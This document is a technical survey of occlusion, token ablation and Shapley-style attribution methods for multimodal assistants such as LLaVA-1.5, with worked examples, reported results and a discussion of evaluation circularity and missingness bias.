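# Occlusion and visual-token ablation as attribution for multimodal assistants

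## How an assistant takes in an image and what removing part of it measures

A multimodal assistant is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. When a user uploads a photograph and asks a question about it, the answer may depend on the object the question names, on the scene around it, or on nothing in the image. The last case is possible because the text alone can make one answer likely whatever the image shows, a tendency known as the language prior. We can't tell from a correct answer alone which of these it depended on.

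Attribution is the attempt to find out which parts of the input an answer depended on. One way is to remove a part and see whether the answer changes. An experimenter can do this by occlusion, covering part of the image and rerunning the whole model, or by token ablation, removing the content of some of the vectors that represent the image inside the model. Occlusion comes from work on image classifiers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square hid a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped, and "tennis ball" became the top label if the dog's ball was still visible.

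*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods within one framework. Each method specifies how to remove parts of the input, which model behaviour to measure, and how to turn the changes in that behaviour into a number for each part. For a multimodal assistant, the method must also specify the stage of processing at which parts are removed, because the image takes several forms before the model produces an answer.

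### From pixels to words in LLaVA-1.5

Much of the research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). Its design is old, but the model is easy to study because each vector it receives from the image corresponds to one small square of the picture. An example input is a street photograph with the question "What colour is the bus?"

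*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) describes software that first pads the photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a crop instead. The software then divides the square into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Anyone who matches objects to tokens has to check whether their copy of the model pads or crops, because a wrong guess shifts objects on the grid.

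The patches enter the vision encoder, here CLIP ViT-L/14, a network trained to match images with their captions. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from all the patch positions to update each one. The encoder outputs 576 vectors, one per patch position.

The projector, a small two-layer network, then converts each vector into a visual token, which is an input for the language model. The original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), used a single matrix instead. The tokens keep the order of the patches, row by row from the top left, so the patch in row $r$ and column $c$, counting from zero, becomes token $24r + c$. A bus that covers rows 10 to 12 and columns 5 to 8 therefore corresponds to three separate runs of tokens, 245–248, 269–272 and 293–296.

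The tokens of the question follow the visual tokens, and the language model, Vicuna, processes the whole sequence. Its attention runs one way: each position reads itself and earlier positions. The question can therefore read the picture, while the visual tokens, which come first, never read the question. At the last position the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. One entry becomes the next piece of the answer and joins the sequence, and the computation repeats. The probability of a complete answer $a = (a_1, \dots, a_L)$ is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

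$$p(a \mid \text{image, question}) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(a_t \mid \text{image, question}, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Newer models keep this outline but change how patches become tokens. Many merge neighbouring patches. Gemma 3 turns an 896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), so each token covers a block of sixteen patches. InternVL3.5 merges blocks of four. It also cuts a large picture into tiles of 448 pixels, encodes each tile separately and adds a thumbnail of the whole, so an object appears at least twice in the sequence. The models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) take up to twelve tiles plus a thumbnail, at 243 tokens per tile, or about three thousand tokens per picture. The Qwen series has let the number of visual tokens vary with image size since Qwen2-VL, as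 *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) sets out. In removal experiments, merging makes the edges of the removed region coarser, since one token can hold a piece of the bus and a piece of the road. Tiling with a thumbnail means that the same object has to be removed from more places in the sequence.

### Where to remove something

The earliest place to remove part of an image is in the pixels. Occlusion replaces the covered pixels with a fill, such as black, blur, noise or an inpainted background. The encoder then recomputes all its vectors, including those for unoccluded patches.

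An experimenter can also drop patches just before the encoder. This type of encoder accepts shorter sequences, so the dropped patches need no fill. The remaining vectors can't contain any information from them.

Researchers can remove visual tokens once the projector has produced them. Deletion takes the tokens out of the sequence, zeroing keeps their places but sets their vectors to zero, and mean replacement replaces each one with an average visual token computed over many images. Schaumlöffel and colleagues use mean replacement right after the projector, before the language model has added any information about position, as do Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*.

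Each layer of the language model then turns a token's vector into a new one, called its hidden state, and the experimenter can overwrite hidden states at any layer. If the experimenter overwrites an image token's hidden state just before layer 10, the first nine layers may already have passed its content to the question's tokens.

Attention knockout leaves the vectors unedited and sets the attention score between two positions to minus infinity at chosen layers, which makes the attention weight zero. This is milder than deletion because, when the words of the question can no longer attend to a visual token, other visual tokens still can, and its content may reach the question through them. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out this difference.

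Removing the bus's pixels differs from removing its tokens, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches by the time visual tokens exist. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, measured how much this mixing matters for small parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. They translated the hidden states at the part's position into vocabulary and checked how highly the part's name ranked. Then they used attention knockout to cut the part's region off from the rest of the image. In LLaVA-1.5, cutting it off only inside the language model lowered the ranking slightly, while cutting it off in both the encoder and the language model lowered it a great deal. Most of the context needed to recognise an ear had evidently come in through the encoder. But cutting the region off in the encoder alone lowered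 the ranking much less than doing both, so the language model can do a good part of the mixing itself when the encoder has not.

In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) showed models the same object in its full scene and on a plain grey background, then compared the hidden states of patches that lay wholly inside the object. The pixels in those patches were identical, but the hidden states had an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of only 0.57 in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.68 in InternVL3.5. These averages are taken over the layers of the language model, so the encoder is not responsible for all of the difference. In LLaVA, however, the similarity rose with depth, so the difference was largest in the early layers, where the language model's own processing could have contributed least to it.

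Token ablation removes a little context along with the object and can leave traces of the object behind. For example, removing the tokens for a bus also removes some information about the street around it, and the street's tokens may still contain information about the bus.

Some current models also receive visual information after the input layer. Qwen3-VL adds features from intermediate layers of its encoder to the outputs of the language model's first three layers, a design named DeepStack after the model that introduced it. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) zeroed one of the two routes at a time, either the input tokens or the features added later. On questions about the attributes of objects, the original DeepStack model scored 79.50% with both routes intact and at least 76.05% with either one zeroed. If an experimenter ablates only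 the input tokens of such a model and the answer doesn't change, this doesn't show that the object did not matter, because the model still receives information about it through the added features.

### Turning removals into numbers

For all these experiments, let $N$ be the set of parts and $n$ their number. The parts may be patches, visual tokens or whole regions, and *MultiSHAP* (2025) also includes the words of the question in $N$. Let $v(S)$ be the score of an answer when only the parts in $S$ are present. Then $v(N)$ is the score with the picture intact, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the score with no picture, which reflects the language prior.

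The leave-one-out effect of part $i$ is the change when that part goes and everything else stays:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

For the 576 visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 this takes 577 runs of the language model, one of them with nothing removed. The mirror image is the effect of adding one part to nothing:

$$v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

Each formula looks at the part in a single setting, either with all the others there or with none. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members, covers every setting in between as well. Suppose the parts arrive one at a time in random order, and note how much the score rises when part $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

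$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. The values of all parts add up to exactly $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Computing them exactly requires every subset, and for 576 tokens the number of subsets has 174 digits, so image applications have to sample or approximate, as *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes. Most of those subsets also leave out large parts of the picture, and such an input may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. Leave-one-out inputs stay much closer to the original picture.

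With only two parts, the exact Shapley value is easy to calculate. The parts can be added in just two orders, so each part's value is the average of its leave-one-out effect and the effect of adding it when the other part is absent. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to divide an answer between the whole image and the whole text of the prompt, which takes one intact run and three masked ones.

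Suppose the parts are two visual tokens, A and B, and $v$ is the probability of the right answer. This probability is 0.1 when both tokens are removed and 0.9 when both are present.

| Case | Only A present | Only B present | Leave-one-out effect of each | Effect of adding each to nothing | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either token is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Both tokens are needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
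| Each token adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When either token is enough, removing one at a time has no effect, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the answer does not depend on the image. Adding tokens one at a time to an empty picture can lead to the same mistake when both are needed. The Shapley value avoids both mistakes, but it is 0.4 in every row, so it does not show how the tokens combine to produce the answer.

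We often want to know the structure. Evidence is necessary if the answer fails without it, and sufficient if the answer holds with it alone. In the first row, each token is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the same information is available from both. This is redundancy. In the second row, each token is necessary but neither is sufficient. Leave-one-out tests necessity, not sufficiency. A zero from it is weak evidence that a part carries no information, especially because visual tokens turn out to be highly redundant.

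InternVL3.5 provides a measured case close to the first row, because it represents an object in both its tiles and its thumbnail. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the object's tokens with an average token and asked the model to list what was in the picture. The share of answers that named the object fell by 9.5 points when they replaced the tokens in the thumbnail, by 6.6 when they replaced those in the tiles, and by 50.1, from 83.3% to 33.2%, when they replaced both. If we treat the two views as the parts and the rest of the picture as fixed, the thumbnail and tiles respectively have leave-one-out effects of 9.5 and 6.6 points, effects of 43.5 and 40.6 when added with the other view absent, and Shapley values of 26.5 and 23.6. By the definition above, the views are largely redundant for naming the object. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this synergy instead, because neither view can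 compensate when both are damaged, but that is true of any two substitutes. The views are less redundant for drawing a box around the object, where replacing the thumbnail's tokens alone lowered the score by 36.4 points, compared with 61.4 for replacing both.

A sufficiency test keeps one part of the image and removes the rest. Vilas and colleagues did this in effect by showing models a single object on a grey background. With only the object, LLaVA-1.5 could tell indoors from outdoors 93.8% of the time, but it picked the right scene out of eight only 58.6% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the full picture. When asked to name the object, LLaVA-1.5 scored 71% with the object alone and 62% with the whole scene, so removing part of an image can raise a score, and leave-one-out effects can be negative. InternVL3.5 did worse without the scene, dropping from 91% to 76%.

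### Which output to score

All of this assumes a choice of $v$, which is not obvious for an assistant that writes free text. A common choice is the log-probability of a fixed answer, usually the one the model gave for the intact picture. The experimenter feeds this answer back in after each removal and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Longer answers get lower sums, so Yuan and colleagues average over the tokens before converting back to a probability. A variant takes the difference between the log-probabilities of two candidate answers, such as "blue" and "red", which cancels changes that affect both equally.

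Such scores are graded and pick up small effects, including ones that don't change the answer. Du and colleagues gave four models features at the later entries in which one object had the wrong colour, while fading the colours at the main entry. The fading increased the wrong colour's effect on the log-probabilities in all four models, even when the fading alone was too mild to cause any errors. That shift matters to someone studying what information a model uses, but may not matter to someone who wants to know why it said "red".

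Whether two tokens count as redundant also depends on the scale. In the third row of the table, each token adds 0.4 to the probability, whichever comes first. In the natural logarithm of the probability, the first token adds 1.61 and the second adds 0.59. The same four probabilities therefore show independent contributions on the probability scale and partial redundancy on the log scale, so anyone claiming that two tokens are redundant should state the scale.

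The other common scores are based on what the model writes. Neo and colleagues used three. They asked "Is there a [object] in this image?" and counted answers that changed from yes to no. They asked for a description and checked whether it still contained the object's name. They also asked specific questions such as "What is on the bed?", started the reply with "It is a" and looked at the next token.

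Checking whether a "yes" answer flips to "no" gives a result that is easy to interpret but coarse, since it misses a removal that lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6. The question also names the object, so the model can draw on its language prior to answer. Some models tend to say yes regardless, as Liu and colleagues report of the original LLaVA, whose training had few short-answer questions. A request for a description doesn't name the object, but the description may stop naming it for reasons unrelated to recognition, because a model that still has the information may mention something else or use a synonym. When Neo and colleagues replaced an object's tokens and their immediate neighbours in LLaVA-1.5, 72% of the descriptions that had named the object no longer did, while only 51% of the yes answers flipped, so the same removal makes the object look considerably more necessary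 when measured by descriptions.

When a reply includes written reasoning, its conclusion can depend on the image partly through the earlier words. For example, the reply might first say that a man wears a cap with a badge and then conclude that he is an officer. Yuan and colleagues traced such a case through the model's attention. The image patch with the cap ranked 164th of 176 when they counted only direct influence on the conclusion, but second when they counted every route through the intermediate words. A removal experiment also misses this indirect influence if it keeps the written reasoning in place and scores only the final word, since the text can still supply what was removed from the image. Scoring the whole reply, or letting the model write a new one after the removal, includes the indirect influence.

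## Masking regions of the picture and scoring the answer

### Sliding a square across the picture

The sliding square that Zeiler and Fergus used on classifiers needs little change to work on an assistant. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*, used it on multiple-choice questions from the U.S. National Chemistry Olympiad. Each question has four options and an image, such as a chart, a molecular structure or a drawing of apparatus. The procedure is:

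1. Run the model on the intact image $I$ and the question $Q$. Note the option it chooses, $a^*$, and the probability $p(a^* \mid I, Q)$ it gives to that option.
2. Paint a black square of 56 by 56 pixels at position $(i,j)$ to get the occluded image $I_{ij}$.
3. Run the model again and compute how far the log-probability of the same option has dropped.
4. Move the square by 28 pixels and repeat until it has passed over the whole image.

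$$D_{ij} = \log p(a^* \mid I, Q) - \log p(a^* \mid I_{ij}, Q)$$

The value is positive for a supportive region, where the black square lowers the model's confidence in its choice, and negative for a suppressive region, where the square raises it. With natural logarithms, a drop of 0.69 means the probability has halved.

The number of runs depends on the size of the image. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has 11 positions in each direction, so it takes 121 occluded runs. The images from the local exams average 1,234 by 630 pixels, and an image of that size has about 900 positions.

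Cui and colleagues compared the maps for a prompt that asked only for a letter and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning first. In a stereochemistry question, the letter-only map concentrated on a single methyl group, and the model wrongly chose B. After reasoning, the model correctly chose C, and the map spread over several groups around the relevant carbon atom. Across questions that the model answered correctly with both prompts, the effects were also large and sharply peaked without reasoning and more evenly spread with it. Cui and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model compare more of the visual evidence.

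That may be right, but the flatter maps could have other causes. If the written reasoning stayed the same while the square moved, the text could have supplied whatever the square hid. The description of the method is unclear about whether the model reasoned again each time. The model was also more confident to begin with when it used reasoning. On the local exams, its average log-probability for the chosen option was −0.072 with reasoning and −0.310 without, corresponding to probabilities of about 0.93 and 0.73.

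### Averaging over random masks

A sliding square hides one region of the picture at a time, so each value on the map is a leave-one-out effect. If a chart shows the same number twice, covering either copy alone may change nothing. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides many random places at once and averages the results.

To make a mask, they take a coarse grid and keep each cell with probability $p$. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image with smooth interpolation, then shift it by a random number of pixels. They avoid masking pixels independently because there would be too many possible masks to sample well, and because scattered changes to single pixels can swing a model's confidence for reasons unrelated to content. They then multiply the image by each mask, which darkens the hidden areas, and record the model's score. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average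 score over the masks that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda)=1\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{K\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(I \odot M_k)\,M_k(\lambda)$$

$K$ is the number of masks and $f$ is the score. For a model that writes text, $f$ can be the probability of the next word after a partial sentence, so the method also applies to assistants. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) includes RISE and the sliding square among its baselines.

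The numbers on a RISE map are not drops. As Covert and colleagues point out, the value is simply the mean prediction when a pixel is included, so a pixel that has no effect gets the average score rather than zero. The ranking still makes sense. If every part stays visible with the same probability $p$, then

$$S(\lambda) - \mathbb{E}[f] = (1-p)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \lambda \text{ visible}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \lambda \text{ hidden}]\bigr)$$

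and ranking parts by $S$ is the same as ranking them by the difference that their presence makes on average.

This average detects redundancy. In the earlier example, either of two tokens, A and B, was enough for a probability of 0.9. If random masks hide each token half the time, the average score is 0.9 when A is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden. The difference is 0.4, whereas A's leave-one-out effect was zero. However, the average needs many runs, and most of the masked pictures look nothing like photographs.

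### Masking segments and objects

Squares and random grids don't follow the outlines of objects. A tutorial from Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, shows how to mask one segment at a time instead. In its example, the open model Gemma 4 31B describes a photograph of a light teal Volkswagen Beetle parked in front of a yellow wall with "two brown wooden doors". The experimenter divides the photograph into either a grid of 20 cells or 14 segments that another model, SAM 2, draws along the edges of objects. The software then fills one region with a plain colour, reruns Gemma and records how the score of each word in the original description changes.

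The result is a value for every segment-word pair, so the experimenter can draw one heatmap for "Volkswagen Beetle" and another for the doors. This takes only 14 or 20 masked runs, but each value describes a whole segment, so the map can't show which part of the car mattered. A mask that follows an object's outline also leaves its silhouette in the picture, and a car-shaped patch of plain colour still suggests a car.

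Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, tested how much the shape of the mask matters. PixelSHAP finds the objects in a picture with a detector and a segmentation model, masks some of them, and lets the assistant write a new answer. A separate model turns the original answer $y$ and the new answer $y'$ into vectors $E(y)$ and $E(y')$, and the score is the cosine similarity between them:

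$$v(S) = \cos\bigl(E(y), E(y')\bigr)$$

Here $S$ is the set of objects left visible. The method uses only the assistant's text, so it also works on closed models. Goldshmidt then estimates a Shapley value for each object.

To test PixelSHAP, Goldshmidt showed GPT-4o photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects. GPT-4o wrote a question about each photograph and named the object someone would need to look at to answer it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which PixelSHAP ranked that object first.

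| Shape of mask | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's outline | 57.6 | 59.6 | 49.3 | 49.8 |
| Box around the object | 53.2 | 58.1 | 43.9 | 50.8 |
| Box that spares neighbouring objects | 60.6 | 67.5 | 49.8 | 52.7 |

Always picking the object nearest the centre would score 37.5%. The box that leaves neighbouring objects uncovered did best on all four models. The plain box changed the answers most on all four, but it identified the object least often on three of them because it also covered parts of other objects. A large change in the answers therefore doesn't show that the attribution is accurate.

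Goldshmidt takes the higher percentages for GPT-4o and Gemini as a sign that these models attend more precisely to the relevant objects. The test can't show whether the difference comes from the models' attention or from errors in the method. If LLaVA bases its answer on the background, a map that highlights the background is correct, but the test counts it as a miss.

Despite its name, PixelSHAP usually only approximates Shapley values. It masks each object once on its own and then masks a few random combinations, so it needs only slightly more runs than there are objects. Goldshmidt cites a 92% correlation between such single removals and exact Shapley values, but that figure comes from earlier work on text prompts. Single removals can also miss objects that are redundant with each other, and a few extra combinations may not correct this.

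### Shapley values for patches

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*, divide the picture into a 12-by-12 grid, which requires no object detector. They estimate a Shapley value for each of the 144 squares, where $v$ is the probability of the model's original answer. Instead of running the model on every subset of squares, they run it on 1,000 randomly masked pictures and train a very small network to predict the answer's probability from the list of visible squares. They then estimate the Shapley values by querying the small network, which takes almost no compute. One explanation takes about 150 seconds for LLaVA-1.5 7B on four RTX 4090 graphics cards. Strictly, the values describe the small network, so the map is wrong wherever that network predicts the assistant's output badly.

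The maps were compared with human judgement. Sixty annotators answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a snowboard in the image?" and marked the three squares that mattered most to their answers. This gave usable annotations for 891 images. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the square that the method ranked first was on average 0.9 squares from the nearest human choice. The distance was 3.6 squares for LVLM-Interpret, a tool that displays the model's attention.

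We learn more about the model from its mistakes than from this agreement. LLaVA-1.5 answered that there was no remote control in one picture, and the map highlighted the wrist of the woman holding it. In another picture it reported a car that was not there, and the map highlighted a truck. A map that only located the object named in the question could not have produced either result.

A related measure, MM-SHAP, gives the picture's share of the total contribution to the answer, but doesn't locate the evidence within the picture. It adds up the absolute Shapley values of all image parts, does the same for all text tokens, and divides each sum by the total of the two. Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, extended it to models that write multi-word answers by averaging over the words. On a standard set of questions about photographs,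 the text accounted for 85% to 97% of the total in the four models they tested. This doesn't mean that the models barely used the pictures, because the text includes the question, without which there is nothing to answer.

### Deletion and insertion scores

All these methods rank regions of the picture, and researchers need a way to compare the rankings. Most use two scores that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with *RISE*. For the deletion score, the experimenter removes pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest and plots the model's score for the answer against the fraction removed. In the supplementary material for *RISE*, Petsiuk and colleagues do this by setting a fixed number of pixels to zero at each step. The deletion score is the area under this curve, and a low value is better because it means the model's score for the answer fell early. For the insertion score, the experimenter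 starts with an empty or blurred picture and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, and a high value is better.

Suppose a picture has four equal regions and the answer starts at a probability of 0.9. If masking the regions one by one in ranked order lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the deletion score is 0.275. If masking them in reverse order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 0.725.

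Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test of saliency maps that does not depend on human opinion. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. A test that checks whether the map falls inside a box that a person drew around the car would give a lower score to a map that correctly includes the road.

### Searching for the best ranking

If a good ranking is one that does well when regions disappear or reappear, an experimenter can search for it directly. EAGLE, which Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, designed for assistants, does this. It first divides the picture into about 64 superpixels, which are small regions of similar colour that follow visible edges. Let $V$ be the set of all regions and let $v(S)$ be the sum of the probabilities of the $m$ answer words under study when only the regions in $S$ are visible. EAGLE scores a set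 of regions by

$$F(S) = \underbrace{v(S)}_{\text{sufficiency}} + \underbrace{m - v(V \setminus S)}_{\text{necessity}}$$

The first part is high if the chosen regions alone reproduce the answer, and the second is high if the answer is lost without them. A greedy search tries every region by itself and keeps the one with the highest $F$. It then tries adding each remaining region to those already chosen, keeps the best, and repeats until it has ranked them all. The saliency map is based on how much $F$ changes at each step.

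For a single region $i$, $F$ equals the leave-one-out effect plus the effect of adding $i$ to an empty picture, up to a constant shared by all regions. These two effects add up to 0.8 in all three rows of the earlier two-token table, so the first step avoids both mistakes from that table.

The cost comes from testing all the remaining regions at every step. With $n$ regions, this takes

$$n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = \tfrac{1}{2}n^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}n$$

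evaluations, or 2,080 for 64 regions. Each evaluation needs the answer's probability for two masked pictures, one with only $S$ and one without it, so the number of runs may be twice that. With the 144 squares that Zhu and colleagues used, the search would need 10,440 evaluations.

Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with two methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the model. For LLaVA-1.5 7B and captions of COCO photographs, the results were:

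| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.530 | 0.532 | 15 s | 37 GB |
| iGOS++ | 0.529 | 0.517 | 36 s | 48 GB |
| EAGLE | 0.597 | 0.455 | 258 s | 16 GB |

EAGLE is the slowest but uses the least memory, because it doesn't store the values needed to compute gradients. It also led on questions from MMVP, a test of visual details, but by smaller margins, with 0.796 against 0.776 for insertion and 0.747 against 0.770 for deletion. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to the language prior, since much of the answer remains probable whichever regions are visible.

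They also use the search to estimate how much each word depends on the picture. They restore the regions in ranked order and add up how far the word's probability lies above its minimum at each step. A word whose probability stays flat scores near zero, which they read as reliance on the language prior. However, they take the minimum only from the first restored region onwards, leaving out the picture with no regions restored. If the first region alone fully restores a word's probability, that word also scores zero, even though it depends entirely on the picture.

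Greedy search has no general guarantee of finding a near-optimal ranking here. The usual guarantee applies to submodular functions, for which a region adds less the more regions are already present. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a score of this kind can't be submodular except in a trivial case, because $F(S) + F(V \setminus S)$ is the same for every $S$. If gains shrank as $S$ grew, this symmetry would force them to grow as well, so every region would have to add a fixed amount regardless of the others, which isn't true of redundant regions.

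PhaseWin also reduces the number of evaluations, which grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $n^2$. It tests all remaining regions once at the start of a phase, sets aside those whose gain is small compared with the best, and compares only the promising ones in detail. Gu and colleagues report rankings almost as good as those of the full search, including for captions from Qwen2.5-VL.

### Whether the grading is circular

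EAGLE ranks regions by optimizing nearly the same quantity that the deletion and insertion scores measure. If we add up $F$ over all the steps of a ranking, the sufficiency part traces the insertion curve, and the necessity part traces the deletion curve upside down. With regions of equal size and the same fill, EAGLE is searching for the ranking with the largest insertion score minus deletion score, so we should expect it to beat methods that optimize something else on these scores.

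Chen and colleagues' own tests show how strongly the grade follows the objective. They ran the search on Qwen2.5-VL 7B with only one half of $F$ at a time:

| Search objective | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |
| iGOS++, for comparison | 0.560 | 0.507 |

Each half of EAGLE's search does well on the score it optimises, so its result on the other score is more informative. The search for necessity alone still beat iGOS++ on insertion, but the search for sufficiency alone did worse than iGOS++ on deletion. So only part of EAGLE's advantage carries over to a score that the search did not target.

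If we want to know which regions change the answer when they disappear, I think defenders of these methods can rightly say that searching for those regions answers the question and that the score confirms the search worked. But this gives no reason to believe that the model's behaviour on heavily masked pictures reflects how it handled the intact one.

Methods that use removal don't automatically score best. Yuan and colleagues applied deletion and insertion to the image tokens of Qwen3-VL 8B. On one benchmark, ReAGent, which estimates importance by repeatedly replacing tokens, had an insertion score of 0.505, compared with 0.600 for Yuan and colleagues' own method, which ranks image tokens using the model's internal attention. Because ReAGent doesn't search for the best curve, its low score is weak evidence about whether EAGLE's scores are inflated.

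A better defence is a test that removes nothing from the picture. Chen and colleagues checked whether the highest point of the map for a word such as "boat" fell inside the box that human annotators had drawn around the boat. For LLaVA-1.5, it did in 80.5% of cases with EAGLE and 66.2% with iGOS++. This test has the weakness that Petsiuk and colleagues described, since the model may have relied on the water, but its errors differ from those of the deletion score. Another partial remedy is to remove regions one way when building the map and another way when grading it. Zhu and colleagues blacked out squares to build their maps, then graded them by replacing pixels with an average of their neighbours.

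Chen and colleagues also corrected wrong answers by removing the regions that EAGLE identified as their causes. InternVL3.5 failed to detect a spoon partly hidden by a fork, but detected it after they removed the head of the fork. In another case, Qwen2.5-VL first answered that there was no truck in the picture. After the removal, it described a truck partly hidden by "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo". The model had detected the mask, so the loss of what was underneath may not be the only reason its answer changed.

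### Keeping the words of a long answer fixed

Most of these methods, though not PixelSHAP, score the model's original words after each removal instead of letting it write a new answer. They do this partly because a new caption may differ in length and word order, which leaves no obvious way to match it to the old one. Fixed words also allow a separate map for each word, and the model can score them all in a single pass instead of generating them one by one.

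However, the earlier words can hide the effect of a removal. In the Captum example, removing the car from the picture should make "Volkswagen" improbable. But the experimenter supplies "Volkswagen" anyway, and "Beetle" is a likely next word whatever the picture shows. The map for "Beetle" may therefore be faint even though the model would not have written the word without the car.

Scoring fixed words also doesn't show what the model would have said instead. The probability of "Beetle" falls whether the new answer would be "car" or "bicycle", and only "bicycle" seriously changes the meaning. PixelSHAP's similarity score can capture that difference, but wording changes unrelated to the masked object also affect it.

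Words that don't depend on the picture make the average less sensitive to masking. Most articles and prepositions remain probable even when the picture is masked, so if the probability of one noun in a twenty-word caption falls from 0.9 to zero, the mean falls by only 0.045. Chen and colleagues therefore report separate results for the words whose score changes by more than 0.2 when they mask the whole image. On these words, EAGLE's deletion score for LLaVA-1.5 captions improves from 0.455 to 0.281, and the gap to iGOS++ widens from 0.06 to 0.10.

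### Which assistants researchers have examined

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* notes that outsiders can submit inputs to many strong models and read the outputs, but can't inspect gradients. Masking is therefore often the only practical kind of attribution for these models. Which masking methods an experimenter can use depends on what the interface returns. PixelSHAP needs only text, the sliding square needs the probabilities of the answer options, and EAGLE needs the probabilities of words that the experimenter supplies.

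In the studies here, the only closed models identified with maps of individual regions are GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Goldshmidt's experiments produced both sets of maps, and both models are far behind the assistants of late 2026. Cui and colleagues tested newer closed models on the chemistry questions, but their paper doesn't name the model behind the occlusion maps. When they removed the whole image, accuracy on the national exams fell by 41.3 points for o4-mini and 40.9 points for GPT-5-nano. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored 2.4 points higher on the local exams without the images. The drops show that the stronger models need the pictures, but not which parts of them matter.

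The evidence on open models is broader. EAGLE reports results for LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. Zhu and colleagues report results for LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V, which is about the same age. Captum's tutorial uses a newer model, Gemma 4, but only on one photograph.

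## How the fill affects occlusion and whether occlusion finds known evidence

Occlusion can lower an answer's score because the fill hides part of the picture and because it adds something, such as a black square, that may never have appeared in the model's training data. Researchers first studied the effect of the added content in image classifiers, where it can outweigh the effect of the hidden content.

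### Missingness bias in image classifiers

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this problem missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. It is error caused by the marks a removal leaves rather than by the loss of content. They compared two classifiers of similar size on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so needs a value at every pixel. For this model, they painted patches of 16 by 16 pixels black. ViT-S is a vision transformer, like the vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5. For this one, they dropped the patches before the first attention layer, and the remaining patches kept their position codes.

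When a random half of the patches was blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified an image of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were blacked out. ViT-S still spread its predictions about evenly over the classes.

This drift matters more for attribution because it can begin before the important content is gone. When Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first, ResNet-50 still changed its predictions quickly. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions had little to do with the original class. When ViT-S changed its prediction, it tended to switch to a related class, such as from flatworm to sea slug.

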